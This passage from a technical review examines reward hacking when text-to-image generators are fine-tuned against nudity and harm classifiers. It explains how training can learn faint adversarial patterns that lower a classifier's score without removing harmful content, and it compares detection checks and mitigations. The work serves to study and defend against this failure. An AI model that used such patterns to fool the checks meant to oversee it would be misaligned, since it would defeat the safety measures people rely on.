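The universal patterns that carried over from one network to another showed that different architectures can share a weakness. Quite different models can also miss visible flaws. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the reward-hacking researchers compared a clean picture with a damaged one. HPSv2 scored the damaged picture higher (0.2896 against 0.2272), as did ORM, which is built on a language model. The object detector Grounding DINO scored the two equally.

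Disagreement between classifiers is therefore more informative than agreement. If the training classifier's harm score falls sharply but a competent held-out classifier's score doesn't, the team has good reason to inspect those pictures. If both scores fall, the artifact may also work on the held-out classifier.

### How well classifiers match human labels

A held-out classifier needs to be accurate as well as independent, which is hard to achieve with the available models. Leng and colleagues compared three safety checkers with human consensus labels on 400 generated images. The checkers agreed with the labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images, and the highest figure was for OpenAI's moderation API. For a binary label, 59% may be little better than guessing, depending on how many of the images were unsafe.

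Even the best of the three checkers disagreed with people on about one picture in nine. A team that measures a nudity rate of 4% with such a checker can't tell from that number alone whether the true rate is 1% or 10%.

UnsafeBench covers more classifiers. On sexual content in AI-generated images, the vision-language model LLaVA had the highest F1 score (0.866), followed by GPT-4V (0.827), and NudeNet had the lowest. But LLaVA uses CLIP to process images, so it may share weaknesses with a training classifier that is also based on CLIP. NudeNet is more independent of such a classifier, but it misses more sexual content.

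GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.709, but labelling 1,000 pictures cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. That is too slow for a very large dataset but practical for a test of a few thousand pictures. Its overall score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how the question was worded, so a team should settle on one wording before the test.

Combining classifiers still leaves many errors. Researchers often flag a picture if either NudeNet or Q16, a CLIP-based classifier for other kinds of harm, flags it. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.665 for this combination. They also found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V labelled as safe, some containing well-known antisemitic symbols.

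Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on their labelled images to make PerspectiveVision, a classifier that teams can run themselves. It averaged 0.836 on five outside datasets, slightly above GPT-4V's 0.830. It would be a reasonable held-out classifier for a generator trained against NudeNet, but less independent if the generator was trained against a CLIP-based detector.

All of these scores come from pictures that nobody had optimised against the classifier. Fine-tuning does optimise the generator's pictures against the training classifier, so it favours those the classifier wrongly scores as harmless. The classifier's benchmark accuracy is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the fine-tuned generator's pictures.

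### Training on one reward and testing on another

Clark and colleagues published numbers that show how much of a gain depends on the choice of reward. On the HPSv2 benchmark, the original model scored 0.2695. DRaFT-1 scored 0.3467 when trained on HPSv2 itself and 0.2875 when trained on PickScore. Training on the other reward therefore gave about 23% of the gain:

$$\frac{0.2875 - 0.2695}{0.3467 - 0.2695} = \frac{0.0180}{0.0772} \approx 0.23.$$

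The prompts seem to matter much less than the reward. When Clark and colleagues kept HPSv2 as the reward but trained on prompts from a different dataset, the model scored 0.3332 and retained about 83% of the gain.

The calculation can't show that the other 77% is reward hacking. HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on different people's choices, and HPSv2 favours more colourful pictures. Some of the missing gain could be real if the generator makes pictures that HPSv2's raters would like and PickScore's would not. The share also depends on how far each run got. With DRaFT-LV it is 21%, mainly because training on HPSv2 reached a higher score.

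The 23% may not be a real improvement either. Both reward models are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, so training on PickScore could raise the HPSv2 score by exploiting a weakness they share.

A more direct check is to train on HPSv2 and see whether PickScore rises too. Clark and colleagues also did this, but call it only an "approximate quantitative measure" of over-optimisation. Kim and Sim point out that such comparisons need models with different weaknesses.

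The comparison should be easier to interpret for nudity than for taste, because two nudity classifiers are at least meant to detect the same thing. A team could first measure how far each classifier's score falls when the content really changes. For suitable pictures, it could use Ruan and colleagues' method for making training pairs. They had GPT-4 rewrite an unsafe prompt as a mild one and used an image generator to edit the harmful picture to match the new prompt, which kept most of the composition.

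Suppose that on such pairs, with labels checked by people, the training classifier's logit falls by 5 on average and the held-out classifier's by 4. If fine-tuning lowers the training classifier's logit by 5 but the held-out classifier's by only 1, the held-out logit has fallen by just a quarter of the expected amount, which is a strong reason to suspect an artifact. A fall of 4 would be reassuring only if the two classifiers don't share a backbone, and people would still need to check a sample of the pictures.

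## What reduces the effect during training?

Of the remedies Clark and colleagues tested, scaling down the LoRA weights after training worked best. This moves the generator part of the way back to the original model, and it worked better than either stopping early or penalizing departure from that model. The tests used preference scores, though, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a safety classifier.

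Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and checked how well the gains carried over to PickScore. Scaling and early stopping need only one training run, because a team can try many scaling factors on the finished weights or go back to saved checkpoints. The penalty needs a new run for every strength. Clark and colleagues used a scaling factor of 0.75 for a model trained on three preference scores at once.

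Because the two scores share a backbone, this comparison can't detect an artifact that raises both. The effect of scaling on a hidden pattern is also unclear. In the earlier linear example, the pattern lowered the harm logit from 2 to −0.95. If a factor of 0.75 leaves the pattern three quarters as strong, the logit is about −0.2, and a classifier with a probability threshold of 0.5 still passes the picture. A factor of 0.5 would bring the logit back above zero, but it may also fade newly learned clothes.

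Early stopping can be based on a validation set, an approach supported by *EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes generators of human motion with differentiable rewards. In a safety run, the team would need human labels or a held-out classifier for validation as well as new prompts, because a pattern that works on many pictures would also keep lowering the training classifier's score on pictures made from new prompts.

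An untested option is to cap the reward, which would act like early stopping for each picture separately. With $r = -\max(\ell, -2)$, the gradient is zero once the harm logit has reached −2, so adding patterns to pictures that already score as clearly harmless would not increase the reward. The generator could still learn to add patterns that lower the logit to −2.

### Penalties for departing from the original model

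The squared difference between the new and old networks' noise predictions, the penalty described earlier, takes its usual name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In symbols, it is

$$\beta\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{orig}}(x_t, c, t)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. A calculation in pixels shows how strongly such a penalty could favour artifacts over real changes. Changing each of the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 costs

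$$150{,}528 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{255}\right)^2 \approx 2.3.$$

Covering a body with clothes might change a fifth of the values by 0.3 each, which costs

$$0.2 \times 150{,}528 \times 0.3^2 \approx 2{,}700.$$

Judging only from its form, the penalty would be more than a thousand times larger for the clothes than for the pattern. The actual penalty applies to noise predictions, which in a latent model concern latents instead of pixels, and no experiment has compared the two penalties.

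The argument is also weaker for the version that Clark and colleagues tested, which compares the networks only in the last denoising step. If the new network has drawn clothes in the earlier steps, both networks receive a nearly finished picture of a clothed person and probably predict similar noise. The penalty is then small for the clothes but applies in full to a pattern added in the last step. A penalty over all the steps would count the clothes as well. If this reasoning holds, a team that wants a penalty in a safety run should apply it only in the late steps.

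Evidence from policy-gradient training suggests that the penalty mostly delays reward hacking. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty slowed how fast the reward rose, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking when they reached similar rewards. Comparing runs at similar rewards makes the finding more convincing, though it is based on how the images looked, and none of the rewards concerned safety.

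*GARDO* reports a more encouraging result. Penalising only the pictures whose reward was most uncertain, about 10% of the total, was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method estimates uncertainty partly from a reward signal that training doesn't optimise. The safety equivalent would be to penalise mainly the pictures on which the training classifier and other classifiers disagree, which seems a better target than every picture that has changed a lot. But GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't halt progress. If the generator had learned a hidden pattern by then, the new reference would contain it, and the penalty would no longer discourage it.

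The penalty can also be too strong. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that anchoring to a weak reference model can pull the generator towards that model's low-quality pictures and work against the reward. In EasyTune's experiments, a KL penalty reduced overfitting and increased variety but slightly lowered quality. Safety training is harder still because the penalty keeps the generator close to the original model, which produces the nudity that training is meant to remove.

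Anchoring the generator to real pictures avoids that difficulty, provided that the pictures are harmless. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called DDRL that does this with the divergence taken from the data's side:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

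The first term doesn't depend on the generator, so reducing the divergence means raising the probability that the generator assigns to the real pictures. Ordinary diffusion training does this approximately. A generator that adds a pattern to everything it draws would fit clean photographs slightly worse. How strongly this discourages a very faint pattern is unknown.

### Making the reward harder to fool

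An adversarially trained classifier has learned to give the right answer even after a small, deliberately harmful change to its input. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the training procedure searches for the worst change within a set size and then adjusts the classifier's weights $w$ to handle it:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\eta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

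where $L$ is the classification loss. In the linear example with $\epsilon = 1/255$, the worst change is the hidden pattern itself, which lowers the logit by 2.95. Adversarial training would therefore push the classifier either to give nude pictures logits well above 2.95 or to rely less on many small weights that add up.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) tested this idea in classifier guidance. The gradients of ordinary classifiers contributed little to the images. A classifier trained adversarially on noisy images, with the denoising step as an extra input, solved this problem. The result is encouraging for safety training, which also depends on the quality of the classifier's gradient. However, fine-tuning applies that gradient thousands of times, so it has more opportunity to find remaining weaknesses.

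Such a classifier resists only changes up to about the size it was trained on, so the generator may still learn to fool it with a stronger pattern. But people are more likely to notice a stronger pattern, so even partial resistance would help.

Random transformations work on the picture instead of the classifier. Before each scoring, the software shifts, crops, blurs or resizes the picture by a random amount, so training maximises the average

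$$\bar r(v) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[r(T(v))\big]$$

over transformations $T$. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses much of its effect when the picture moves, while a clothed person stays clothed. The random shift by a few pixels that Wu and colleagues used is a mild version of this. Like the same alterations in testing, the method should work best against faint, fine patterns.

Adding randomness inside the reward network has worked less well. Clark and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, in the aesthetic predictor. Even at a dropout rate of 0.95, the generator collapsed to similar high-scoring pictures. They also tried rewarding differences between the pictures in a batch. A heavy weight on a perceptual measure of difference increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylised.

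The dropout result doesn't show whether dropout would stop an adversarial pattern. Jena and colleagues proved that maximising an average reward favours a single best picture even when the reward has no flaws, so no amount of noise in the reward network should be expected to restore variety. And if the dropout affected only the small network that the aesthetic predictor adds to CLIP, the generator could still exploit all of CLIP's own weaknesses.

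### Several classifiers at once

Training against several safety classifiers helps if they agree about content but have different weaknesses. Suppose the pixel gradient of classifier $i$ is $s + p_i$, where $s$ is a shared part that points towards real changes and $p_i$ is a pattern specific to that classifier. If the patterns are unrelated and equally long, the average gradient over $n$ classifiers is

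$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big\| = \frac{\|p\|}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Using four classifiers gives a modest gain, halving the length of the adversarial part relative to the real part. In the earlier made-up example, where the pattern's component was ten times that of "more clothing", making the two equal would take a hundred unrelated classifiers. The actual benefit would be smaller because real classifiers share weaknesses, especially those built on the same version of CLIP.

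Basing the reward on the worst classifier score instead of the average can also help. Suppose two classifiers each give an image of a naked figure a harm logit of 2, and a pattern lowers the first logit to −6 without affecting the second. The average falls to −2, which looks like success. The higher logit stays at 2, so a reward based on the worst score doesn't increase.

Liang and colleagues tested combinations of rewards, none of which was a safety score. When they trained only on the object test GenEval, the generator drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding a human-preference score kept the objects and brought back richer scenes. Combining the rewards delayed reward hacking and made it less severe, but shortcuts could still take over in long runs, and Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, training on three rewards at once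 gave a GenEval score of 0.924, compared with 0.976 for training on GenEval alone.

Safety methods often add a reward for matching the prompt, as ShieldDiff does, but with explicit prompts this reward can favour adversarial images. If the prompt asks for a naked person, a naked figure with a hidden pattern that gives it a low harm score can earn a higher total reward than a clothed figure, because it matches the prompt better. Measuring the match against a harmless rewriting of the prompt would remove this conflict.

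Safety rewards in published work are often simpler than any of these designs. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) sets the reward to one minus the NSFW probability from a single public detector, although it learns from reward values, not the detector's gradient. *SafeDiffusion-R1* attributes its lowest nudity count largely to aggressive penalisation without positive examples, and cautions that this may affect related subjects.

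| Remedy | Where researchers have tested it | Tested with a safety reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling LoRA weights, early stopping | Preference scores | No known test |
| KL penalty | Preference scores, object checks, human motion | No known test of its effect on artifacts |
| Dropout in the reward network | Aesthetic score | No known test |
| Adversarially trained classifier | Guidance during generation | A resistant NSFW detector exists, but no known training run uses it |
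| Random transformations | Small random shifts with a preference score | No known test |
| Several rewards | Object checks, prompt matching and preference scores | Two detectors in Han and Lee, without a one-detector comparison |
| Prompt-matching term | ShieldDiff, Han and Lee | Yes, for quality and prompt matching but not for hidden patterns |

### A frozen generator with one adjustable number

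Another approach is to limit what training can change, but freezing the generator's weights is not enough by itself. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that keep the generator frozen and optimise its noise for each picture. When the reward was darkness, an existing method produced almost completely black pictures and left out the white cat that the prompt asked for. That method limited how far the noise could move, but *MIRA* shows that tiny changes to the noise can produce very different pictures.

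One remedy is to penalize how far fine-tuning shifts the distribution of generated pictures. People preferred the results to those of the existing method about 80% of the time. In practice, the penalty compares a single total from the new picture's denoising run with one from the original's. Two quite different pictures can have the same total, so the penalty can miss a hidden pattern.

Han and Lee restrict the optimisation much more. They freeze the generator and use a small separate network, the policy, to set how strongly to suppress unsafe content. The policy outputs a single number between 0 and 1 at each intervention. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it intervenes at nine of the 50 denoising steps, so it controls only nine numbers per picture.

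At each intervention, the frozen generator predicts the noise three times: without a prompt ($\epsilon^\varnothing$), with the user's prompt ($\epsilon^c$) and with a prompt that describes unsafe content ($\epsilon^u$). The differences $\Delta^c = \epsilon^c - \epsilon^\varnothing$ and $\Delta^u = \epsilon^u - \epsilon^\varnothing$ show how each prompt changes the prediction. Where the two differences have the same sign and the unsafe one has a size of at least 0.05, the unsafe direction is

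$$d_j = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta^u_j)\,\min\big(|\Delta^c_j|,\, |\Delta^u_j|\big),$$

and everywhere else it is zero. The generator then continues with

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon^\varnothing + 7.5\,\Delta^c - 3a\,d,$$

where $a$ is the policy's number. The factor 7.5 is ordinary classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect to make pictures follow it more closely. Since $d$ is never larger than $\Delta^c$, even $a = 1$ removes at most 3 of these 7.5 units, or 40% of the prompt's effect at any one point.

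The policy has little room to create an adversarial pattern because it can weaken parts of the prompt's effect but can't choose the value of individual pixels. It could still exploit a detector through some combination of strengths for those parts, for example one that happens to produce a style in which the detector misses nudity, though a viewer would probably notice that.

The policy also learns by reinforcement learning, without the detectors' gradients. During generation, it receives a reward when the estimated harm score falls, and a penalty for strong interventions and for moving far from the original denoising path. At the end, it receives a reward for aesthetic quality and for matching the prompt, minus the finished picture's harm score. Without this final reward, safety was about the same, but the distance from real pictures rose from 15.76 to 18.43 and the pictures matched their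 prompts less well.

For speed, the small network trained to imitate NudeNet and the OpenAI moderation API computes the harm score during generation. Han and Lee attacked this network by changing the latents directly to evade it, which raised the share of harmful cases it missed from 4% to 13%. Some changes to the latents can therefore fool the network, but the attack could change them freely within a small distance, which the policy can't do. On pictures made under the policy's control, the network missed 6%.

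The main results use the same two detectors that supplied the training reward. Han and Lee also scored the pictures with Q16, which was not used in training. The table gives the share of pictures classified as inappropriate. The adversarial prompts are the ordinary unsafe prompts, rewritten by attack methods to get past safety measures.

| Generator and prompts | Training detectors: original | Training detectors: with policy | Q16: original | Q16: with policy |
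|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, ordinary | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, adversarial | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, ordinary | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, adversarial | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

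In almost every row, the improvement is at least as large on Q16 as on the training detectors, which one would expect if the content had really changed. The check is weaker for nudity than for violence or gore, because Q16 mainly covers harms other than nudity. Q16 also uses CLIP, as do the aesthetic and prompt-matching rewards, and no people rated the pictures.

The restriction may also limit how safe the generator can become, since about a fifth of the pictures are still inappropriate. SAFREE, an existing method that requires no training, also reached 0.21 on ordinary prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Han and Lee acknowledge that a single number may not be enough for prompts that combine several kinds of unsafe content, and that the policy inherits the blind spots of its detectors.

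### Learning from pairs of pictures

Preference optimisation lets training change the generator's weights but doesn't use a classifier's gradient. The generator learns from a fixed set of picture pairs, each with a label for the better picture. For a noisy version $I_t$ of a picture $I$, let

$$\Delta(I) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{orig}}(I_t, c, t)\|_2^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(I_t, c, t)\|_2^2$$

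be how much better the new network predicts the added noise $\epsilon$ than the original does. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(K\,[\Delta(I^+) - \Delta(I^-)]\big),$$

where $I^+$ is the preferred picture, $I^-$ is the rejected one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $K$ is a constant. The loss falls when the network gets better at denoising the preferred picture relative to the rejected one.

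Ruan and colleagues used about 7,000 picture pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 for harmless ones. Their harm model contributes to one choice per pair, whereas a classifier's gradient provides a value for every pixel of every training picture. The pictures also exist before training starts, so training can't search for new ones that exploit the harm model. The generator could learn an adversarial pattern only if the preferred pictures already tended to contain it.

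The weak point is the labels. Ruan and colleagues label as preferred the picture with the higher value of

$$R(c, I) - \lambda\, C(I),$$

where $R$ is PickScore, $C$ is the harm model's score and $\lambda$ is a weight. PickScore takes the prompt into account, so for an explicit prompt it may well favour the harmful picture. That picture then wins the label if its lead in PickScore is larger than $\lambda$ times the difference in harm. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 26.0% to 22.1%. A further rise to 0.25 brought it only to 21.5%, and pictures of harmless prompts matched their text less well.

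Mistakes in the harm model also carry over to the generator. The harm model was trained on GPT-4o's judgements, so if GPT-4o tends to rate painted nudes as harmless, the labels will favour them and the generator may learn to make its nudes look like paintings. Editing the harmful pictures into safe ones, as Ruan and colleagues did, could have a similar effect if it leaves slight traces such as smoother skin. Because these traces would appear mainly in the preferred pictures, the generator could learn them along with the added clothes.

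With Ruan and colleagues' method, the average share of inappropriate pictures across seven categories of harm fell from 35.5% to 17.1%, but the share for illegal activity rose from 10.2% to 19.8%. They suggest that their training data contained too few examples of that category. Nudity can also be reduced without preference pairs. On one set of sexual prompts, NudeNet detections fell from 485 to 43 with their method and to 47 with RECE, which edits the generator's cross-attention weights directly instead of training on image scores.

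A fixed set of pairs has a practical advantage over direct reward gradients because a team can have people check the labels before training starts, and 7,000 pairs are few enough to check in full. Direct reward-gradient training generates its images as it goes, so the team can't check them in advance.
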